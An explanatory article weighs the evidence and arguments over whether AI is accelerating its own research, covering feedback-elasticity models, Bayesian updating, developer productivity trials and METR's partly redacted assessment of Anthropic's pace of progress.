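# Lasting rational disagreement over whether AI research is accelerating itself

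## What do people disagree about when they ask whether AI research is speeding itself up?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) can help make better AI, so that each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement in 1965, arguing that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. By 2026 the companies building the most capable models, including Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), were using those models in their own research. Some observers therefore think that AI is already speeding up its own development and that the gains will compound. Others see the same evidence and expect rapid progress that depends on ever more researchers, chips and money.

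Well-informed people disagree about whether AI research is speeding itself up, and the data published so far has not brought them together. Probability theorists, economists and philosophers have long studied when shared evidence must lead people with different starting beliefs to agree. Their results apply only once it is clear what the disagreement is about, and writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Some use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything people have invented. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set the term aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps getting faster even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and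 computing power, stop growing.

### Three questions

People who argue about whether AI research is speeding itself up often run three questions together:

- Is AI progress faster than it was before?
- Is AI the cause of the speedup?
- Would the speedup sustain itself if human labour and computing power stopped growing?

The question of pace is the easiest to answer, since it requires only measuring capability over time. The closest outside look so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

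Cause is harder to establish, because it requires a guess at what would have happened without AI. METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration and called the figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model. An OpenAI employee replied in the newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026) that other kinds of compute matter too. Companies also buy inference compute, which runs finished models, including the AI systems that write code and design experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company gets twice as much research done because it buys vastly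 more chips for its AI workers, both AI and the chips caused the speedup. Even if METR's attribution is right, it doesn't show how much of the speedup would remain if the company's chip budget were frozen.

Every measurement of AI progress comes from a period when inputs such as staff and computing power were growing rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that global AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even a very steep trend in AI progress therefore cannot show directly what would happen if those inputs stopped growing.

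A person can therefore believe, without contradiction, that progress has sped up, that AI is the main reason, and that the speedup will fade. Hyperdimensional comes close to this position by distinguishing weak from strong recursion. Weak recursion is the historical norm. Smiths used iron to make more iron, for example, and railways carried the materials for further railways. Strong recursion would mean a technology that plans and builds its successor on its own, and Hyperdimensional sees almost no evidence of it in METR's findings. This distinction depends on who does the work, whereas self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. A loop could compound while a fixed number of human researchers still took part in it, and a fully automated loop could slow down if good ideas became scarce quickly enough.

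### The simplest model

In the simplest model, better algorithms make better AI, which then improves the algorithms further. Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, so algorithms are twice as good when training takes half the computing power.

The feedback elasticity measures the strength of this loop. It is the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement (the absolute amount of improvement per month) when algorithms get 1% better and outside inputs stay fixed. The dividing line is 1 because algorithms that are 1% better must improve by a 1% larger amount each month to keep the same percentage growth rate. If A is the level of algorithms and e is the elasticity, the pace is proportional to A^e, so the growth rate, which is the pace divided by A, is proportional to A^(e − 1).

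If the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, but progress continues. At exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, so progress is exponential. Above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, so the acceleration sustains itself. The table shows how many months each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes in each case. The elasticities and the 12-month starting point are invented, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

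| Feedback elasticity | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.5, with research output doubled once at the start | 6 | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |

At an elasticity of 1.5, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, though no real process could do so.

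The bottom row shows what happens when an AI assistant doubles researchers' output once. Progress immediately runs twice as fast, and anyone measuring it then would report a dramatic acceleration. But the elasticity is still 0.5, so each doubling takes longer than the last, and after about 14 months the doubling time is back to a year. If staff and chips continue to grow, they keep the pace up, and the assistant adds a temporary lift to whatever growth those inputs support. For progress to compound, every improvement in algorithms has to make the assistant better at research again, by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the work. Even a reliable finding that AI doubles researchers' output would therefore leave the elasticity unknown, because estimating it requires knowing how much more the next model adds.

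Two effects make up the elasticity. The first, present in every field, is the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it has been well below 1, which is why steady progress there has taken more and more researchers. The second is that better AI speeds up AI research, and its size is the product of the effects at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past discoveries contribute 0.4, that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI raises the pace of improvement by 0.8%. The AI loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the total is 0.8. If AI became more useful to researchers, so that the last figure rose to 1.4%, the total would be 1.1, above the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that today's loops are below the threshold but strengthening.

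The elasticity can also fall back after crossing 1. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total needed would fall by half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt and think spurts are likely, because AI helps most with work whose results are easy to check. They also warn that acceleration could stay narrow, with AI improving rapidly at optimising algorithms while its abilities in messier parts of the economy advance at the usual speed.

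The answer also depends on what counts as an outside input. Better AI earns revenue, which buys chips, which help make better AI. A test that holds computing power fixed leaves out this loop. With the loop included, acceleration could sustain itself even where better algorithms alone would not be enough. Two people who agree on every number could still give different answers if only one of them counts chips bought with AI revenue as part of AI research speeding itself up.

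### The two views

The self-acceleration view is that AI progress is, or soon will be, self-sustaining. Its best defenders accept that ideas get harder to find. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome those diminishing returns. One reason is that top researchers are scarce. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says the number of people behind the biggest innovations is in the "double digits", whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an equally able AI system.

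The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, argues that AI systems have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever they can check their answers and practise thousands of times, as in programming contests. He argues that AI research is checkable in the same way, and that it rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He reckons that an automated researcher, working faster than a person and around the clock, would do about 50 times as much each week. METR's findings give this view some support, since METR saw no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. They also suggest that its weakest step is the move from tasks with a clear score to research as a whole, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR judged that AI could not yet make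 highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training.

On the ordinary-progress view, AI progress is fast, but growing inputs drive it and diminishing returns slow it. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gives the fullest popular statement of this view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He agrees that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects superhuman ability in fields such as formal mathematics, where machines can verify every answer. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He points to OpenAI's internal records, in which models completed research tasks without human help only 86% of the time, even when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. Fully autonomous research would require completing many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months. In a sequel,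 *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that experiments so far show that many agents working in parallel solve more problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems soon flatten out.

Naam concedes that his comparison of OpenAI's records with public benchmarks is not like for like. A tool that often needs human help can still speed up the people who use it, so the records are better evidence about autonomy than about acceleration. People who hold this view also disagree about how fast AI is progressing. Naam argued in September 2026 that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but stress that each unit of it has cost more research money than the last. Smith reduces the dispute to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them,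 or equivalently, whether the feedback elasticity is below or above 1.

### What the same evidence does to two different starting points

Suppose that one person from each camp reads the same new result. Each begins with a prior, which is the probability that he or she gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability afterwards. Let the hypothesis be that AI progress is, or soon will be, self-sustaining. The result has one likelihood if the hypothesis is true, meaning how probable the result would then be, and another if it is false. The Bayes factor is the first likelihood divided by the second. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability for a hypothesis divided by the probability against it:

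posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

In this example with invented numbers, a believer starts with a 60% probability (odds of 1.5 to 1) that progress is self-sustaining, and a sceptic starts with 5% (odds of 1 to 19). Both learn that a company's pace of progress has doubled. They agree that the doubling had a 45% chance of happening if progress is self-sustaining and a 15% chance if it is not, since extra chips or a one-off gain could produce it too. This gives a Bayes factor of 3, which triples each person's odds. The believer's odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and the sceptic's rise to 3 to 19, or 14%.

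Both now think the hypothesis more likely, and neither has made a mistake. The believer's odds are still 28.5 times the sceptic's, because Bayes' rule multiplied both odds by the same number, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 55 points to 68. The same Bayes factor moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 0 or 100%, so the believer gained 22 points and the sceptic gained 9.

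The same arithmetic applies to reactions to METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones, and that a major update now was a sign of an earlier mistake. The second claim doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Given evidence with a Bayes factor of 3, someone at 90% should move to 96%, and someone at 30% should move to 56%.

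More evidence in the same direction would eventually narrow the gap, as convergence theorems make precise. If further results brought the combined Bayes factor to 100, the believer would stand at 99% and the sceptic at 84%. But this example is a favourable case, because both people think the hypothesis possible, trust the measurement, and agree on how probable the result would be whether or not the hypothesis is true. Readers of METR's assessment have less to go on, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. What, then, must hold for shared data to close a gap like this?

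## Do AI assistants speed up software and research work?

Besides METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, researchers have published many measurements of how AI affects its users' work. Most concern uplift, which is how many times more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because researchers measured the effect at different points between a single task and a research result.

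### From faster tasks to faster research

If AI halves the time a programmer takes to fix a bug, the programmer's total output rises only a little when fixing bugs fills a small part of the week. A team gains only if colleagues can check and use the extra code, and research speeds up only if it leads to better experiments. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them and analysing the results. They point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

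The table follows one research project through these steps, using invented numbers. AI writes code five times as fast as the researchers did and helps with nothing else. In the last column, the extra code also takes longer to review.

| Days spent on | Without AI | Code written 5 times as fast | Same, with more to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Reviewing code | 20 | 20 | 26 |
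| Choosing ideas, waiting for experiments, interpreting results | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Whole project | 100 | 76 | 82 |
| Speed of the project | 1 | 1.32 | 1.22 |

Making one step five times as fast makes the whole project 22% faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly and reviewing it took no longer, the project would go only 1.43 times as fast, a limit described by Amdahl's law.

The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they can do more of whatever AI has made faster, such as running experiments that would once have taken too long to program. The gain can then exceed the table's figure, by an amount that depends on how useful the extra work is. Counting code doesn't show how useful it is. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified,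 a well-known coding benchmark.

### Trials on single tasks

Randomised trials give the clearest answer for a single task, because chance decides when people may use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers described each task before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. Fixing the tasks in advance mattered because earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can inflate those counts without getting more done. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

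The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. Outside economists had forecast a 39% cut, and outside machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing this result to all uses of AI. The projects were large and old, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, with strict quality standards and contributors who knew them well. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. In one, developers built a basic web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data. The trial also dates from the first half of 2025, and the tools have improved a great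 deal since. The most important finding for later evidence is that developers who had just done the work misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their speed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

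METR itself does not trust these estimates. By late 2025, many developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the trial missed some of the people with the highest expectations of AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would probably have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off regardless of their views on AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

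METR concluded that the estimates were probably a lower bound and only very weak evidence of the size of the true speedup. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models do speed developers up materially, but that trials of this kind have become unreliable. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger TFD reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's account of the bias, since developers had some idea of which tasks would benefit. But the estimates cover only tasks that developers were willing to submit, so they can't show how much time AI would have saved on the ones they withheld.

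### A company that tried to double its output

Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI to appear in them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged, or accepted, pull requests per engineer.

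The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. On their main estimate, AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with continued use.

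The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Estimates of the average gain after adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the most productive may simply have used it more. He and colleagues checked whether people had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. But they acknowledge that none of their checks measure how much the extra code accomplished.

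As in the invented project, the extra code also had to be reviewed. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI review code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring about quality, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects.

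Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending that grows much faster than output is consistent with the ordinary-progress view. The company set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

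### AI agents doing research alone

Most studies of software work provide little evidence about the other stages of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, tested whether AI agents could carry a project from a question to a finished paper. They gave each of two agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the question behind a different paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and access to computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

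The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Humans helped only with matters such as fixing a bug in the agent software and extending the deadline. This surprised the team's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix.

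The agents lacked research judgement. They proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but kept the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the human reviewers, objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

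Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models. Like the OpenAI records that Naam cites, their result is better evidence about autonomy than about uplift.

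### What Anthropic's staff report

The largest estimates come from asking people how much AI helps them. In a survey summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers reported a median increase of between 1.4 and 2 times in the value of their work, though METR considers this figure open to doubt. Reported gains are higher at Anthropic, where a company survey in March 2026 gave a median of four times the output, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff in informal Slack polls said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as the top of the range.

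Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would require AI assistance to be as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, including time spent in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models helped this much.

METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because, according to Infobae, respondents had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company. METR had found similar faults in an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company cited in its February 2026 risk report. In its review of that report, METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the survey, and noted that its own research had shown how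 hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The 2025 trial shows how wrong such answers can be. Still, if staff exaggerate by a similar factor each time, a doubling between two polls could reflect a real improvement in the models, even though neither figure is right.

Kwa tried a route that doesn't depend on opinions. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and used a standard economic formula in which research output depends equally on code and on everything else:

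research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. A more general formula, which lets code and other work replace each other more or less easily, gives 2.75 to 2.91. The estimate depends more on how useful the extra code is. If AI mainly speeds up the less important code, the estimate falls to between about 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and research output roughly doubles. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but noted that some of his colleagues at METR disagree and that no second person had checked the mathematics.

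A company's research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speedup is roughly the researchers' uplift to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power of 0.45. Under this rule, with computing power unchanged, the researcher uplift of 2.5 that corresponds to eight times as much code speeds up the company's research about 1.7-fold. Doubling the pace of research with the same computing power would require an uplift of about 3.5 per researcher.

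### Which findings conflict

The clearest contradiction is between what the developers in METR's first trial believed and what the trial measured, since both concern the same people doing the same tasks. The two METR trials contradict each other less clearly, because the tools improved between them and the confidence intervals for the original developers overlap slightly, from 2% to 9% slower. The slowdown in the first trial is also compatible with the gains that He and colleagues found, because that trial took place entirely in mature projects. At their company, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

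The rejected papers don't refute the reports of large gains at Anthropic either, because Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and supply the judgement themselves. The twelvefold figure is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate that the company as a whole is progressing about twice as fast. Under Greenblatt's rule, a twelvefold uplift would speed up research nearly fourfold even without more computing power. Staff may be overestimating their gains, or the rule may give too much weight to researchers' labour. The newest internal model may also not have had time to affect the models METR measured. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

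Supporters of the self-acceleration view and the ordinary-progress view could accept all these measurements and still expect different things, depending on how much of AI research they think resembles the engineering that agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is raising a well-defined score. If most of it is raising scores, faster engineering should lead to faster progress. If much of it depends on choosing the right question, the people who choose will limit progress, however quickly AI can write the code.

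## Is AI progress accelerating, and how much of that is due to AI?

Analysts can measure how fast models improve, which studies of individual workers do not measure, by scoring successive models on one scale and checking whether the scores have begun to rise faster. They can then look for the cause. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far because METR could include models that the public has never used.

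### METR's estimate

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post by Bot Mutiny, reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that it neither requested nor received access to them.

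METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), explains how such scores work, using a mathematics index that it built on a scale comparable to ECI's. Each question has a difficulty b, each model has an ability θ, and

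probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Analysts choose the values that best fit all the results at once, so they can place models that took different tests on the same scale.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the length of coding task a model can complete 80% of the time doubles with every five-point gain in ECI. If the same holds for AECI, that length used to double about every four months and now doubles about every two.

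### How much depends on the analysis

As Brinsa points out, the confidence interval covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The scale is also uncertain, because nobody can observe a question's difficulty directly. Analysts must assume how difficulties are spread, and that assumption affects the measured distance between strong models. When METR varied it, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

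The estimate also falls, to 1.4, when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case those companies' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

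Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump and then carried on at its old pace. In 2026 it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than its previous flagships, and one unusually strong model can lift a trend line for months. METR argues that several newer, unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump. According to Infobae, those models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards. This also fitted well, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times when dprkay allowed ten weeks for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research. These fits are informal, and dprkay had Claude draw the charts.

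| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, with the release of Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| dprkay, a jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 to 1.69 |

These figures make some acceleration likely but don't establish a doubling. METR's overall judgement of about twofold also draws on evidence other than benchmarks. Not everyone on its team agreed, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

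People on either side can accept an acceleration of this size, because they disagree mainly about its cause and its future. Even Naam, who saw no sign of acceleration in September, accepted by November that Anthropic had sped up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes much of the gain to the company catching up with its competitors.

### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can examine the AECI trend themselves, as dprkay did, but they can check much less of METR's evidence on causes and bottlenecks. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and its agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The findings did depend on it, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

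Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other companies how to achieve it, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He also said Anthropic planned to share its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. He points out that OpenAI and Google have published more detailed data about how AI performs on their own research.

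In at least one case, according to secondhand accounts, Anthropic's private evidence pointed to faster progress than its public evidence did. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read both the public and private versions of the company's August report. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

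### A second speedup, or the first one arriving late

Anthropic's acceleration followed an earlier one across the industry. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, including ECI and METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete. One curve was a straight line, meaning steady progress. Others bent upwards, and the steepest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict later models' results, then added another observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve just because it is flexible enough to fit past data.

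Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines predicted best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, since two straight lines imply one change of pace, while a hyperbola implies that progress will keep speeding up.

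Epoch's explanation for the break is that, over the same few months, companies used more computing power to run models and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error and receives a reward for success. This explanation does not involve AI doing research.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applies this explanation to METR's result, arguing that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began improving faster and took the lead, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when the slope of their progress also suddenly doubled. On this account, two companies each sped up once, rather than the industry's leading edge speeding up twice to four times its original pace. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. Nostalgebraist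 asks why anyone should credit them with the second, when Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

This argument about cause is a good one for the ordinary-progress view. It fits the timing and would explain why METR's estimate shrinks when it includes other developers. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The argument does less to explain METR's judgement that AI's contribution had become dominant by October 2026. Supporters of the self-acceleration view can reply that two breaks of equal size need not have the same cause, and that Anthropic's coding agents were far more useful in 2026 than any company's had been in 2024. Companies probably have private evidence that would show how much of the second break came from reinforcement learning.

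### Easily checked tasks and everyday research

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and benchmarks need such tasks too, so it could raise benchmark scores while progress on other work stayed slower. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration lean heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line, but Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to reliably detect a change in the trend. METR acknowledges the same limitation in its estimate for Anthropic, since AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the overall improvement. It adds that the estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

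Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is large. From data Google and OpenAI released on their own staff's AI use, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how METR defines the length of a task. METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. However, this difference in definition should affect the level of the curve but not its growth. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict, which is harder for the self-acceleration view to explain. Researchers may hand over more difficult work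 as models improve, so a 15-minute task in October may not have been comparable to one in June. Like OpenAI's earlier records, these figures measure autonomy more than speed.

METR has since published results for publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are advancing quickly and have become harder to measure. Better benchmarks would help measure the pace of progress but would not show what is causing it.

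### How much of the speedup is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that the other 20% of the increase would have raised it to 1.2 times its old level without AI, so AI makes progress 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is close to the 1.7-fold speedup that follows from Kwa's estimate of researchers' uplift. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though Kwa works at METR and both calculations depend on Anthropic's data. If the pace had risen only 1.4-fold, the same 80% share would mean that AI speeds up progress 1.3-fold.

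METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic kept increasing its training compute, which probably still drives a good part of its progress, but compute growing at the same rate as before cannot explain why progress sped up.

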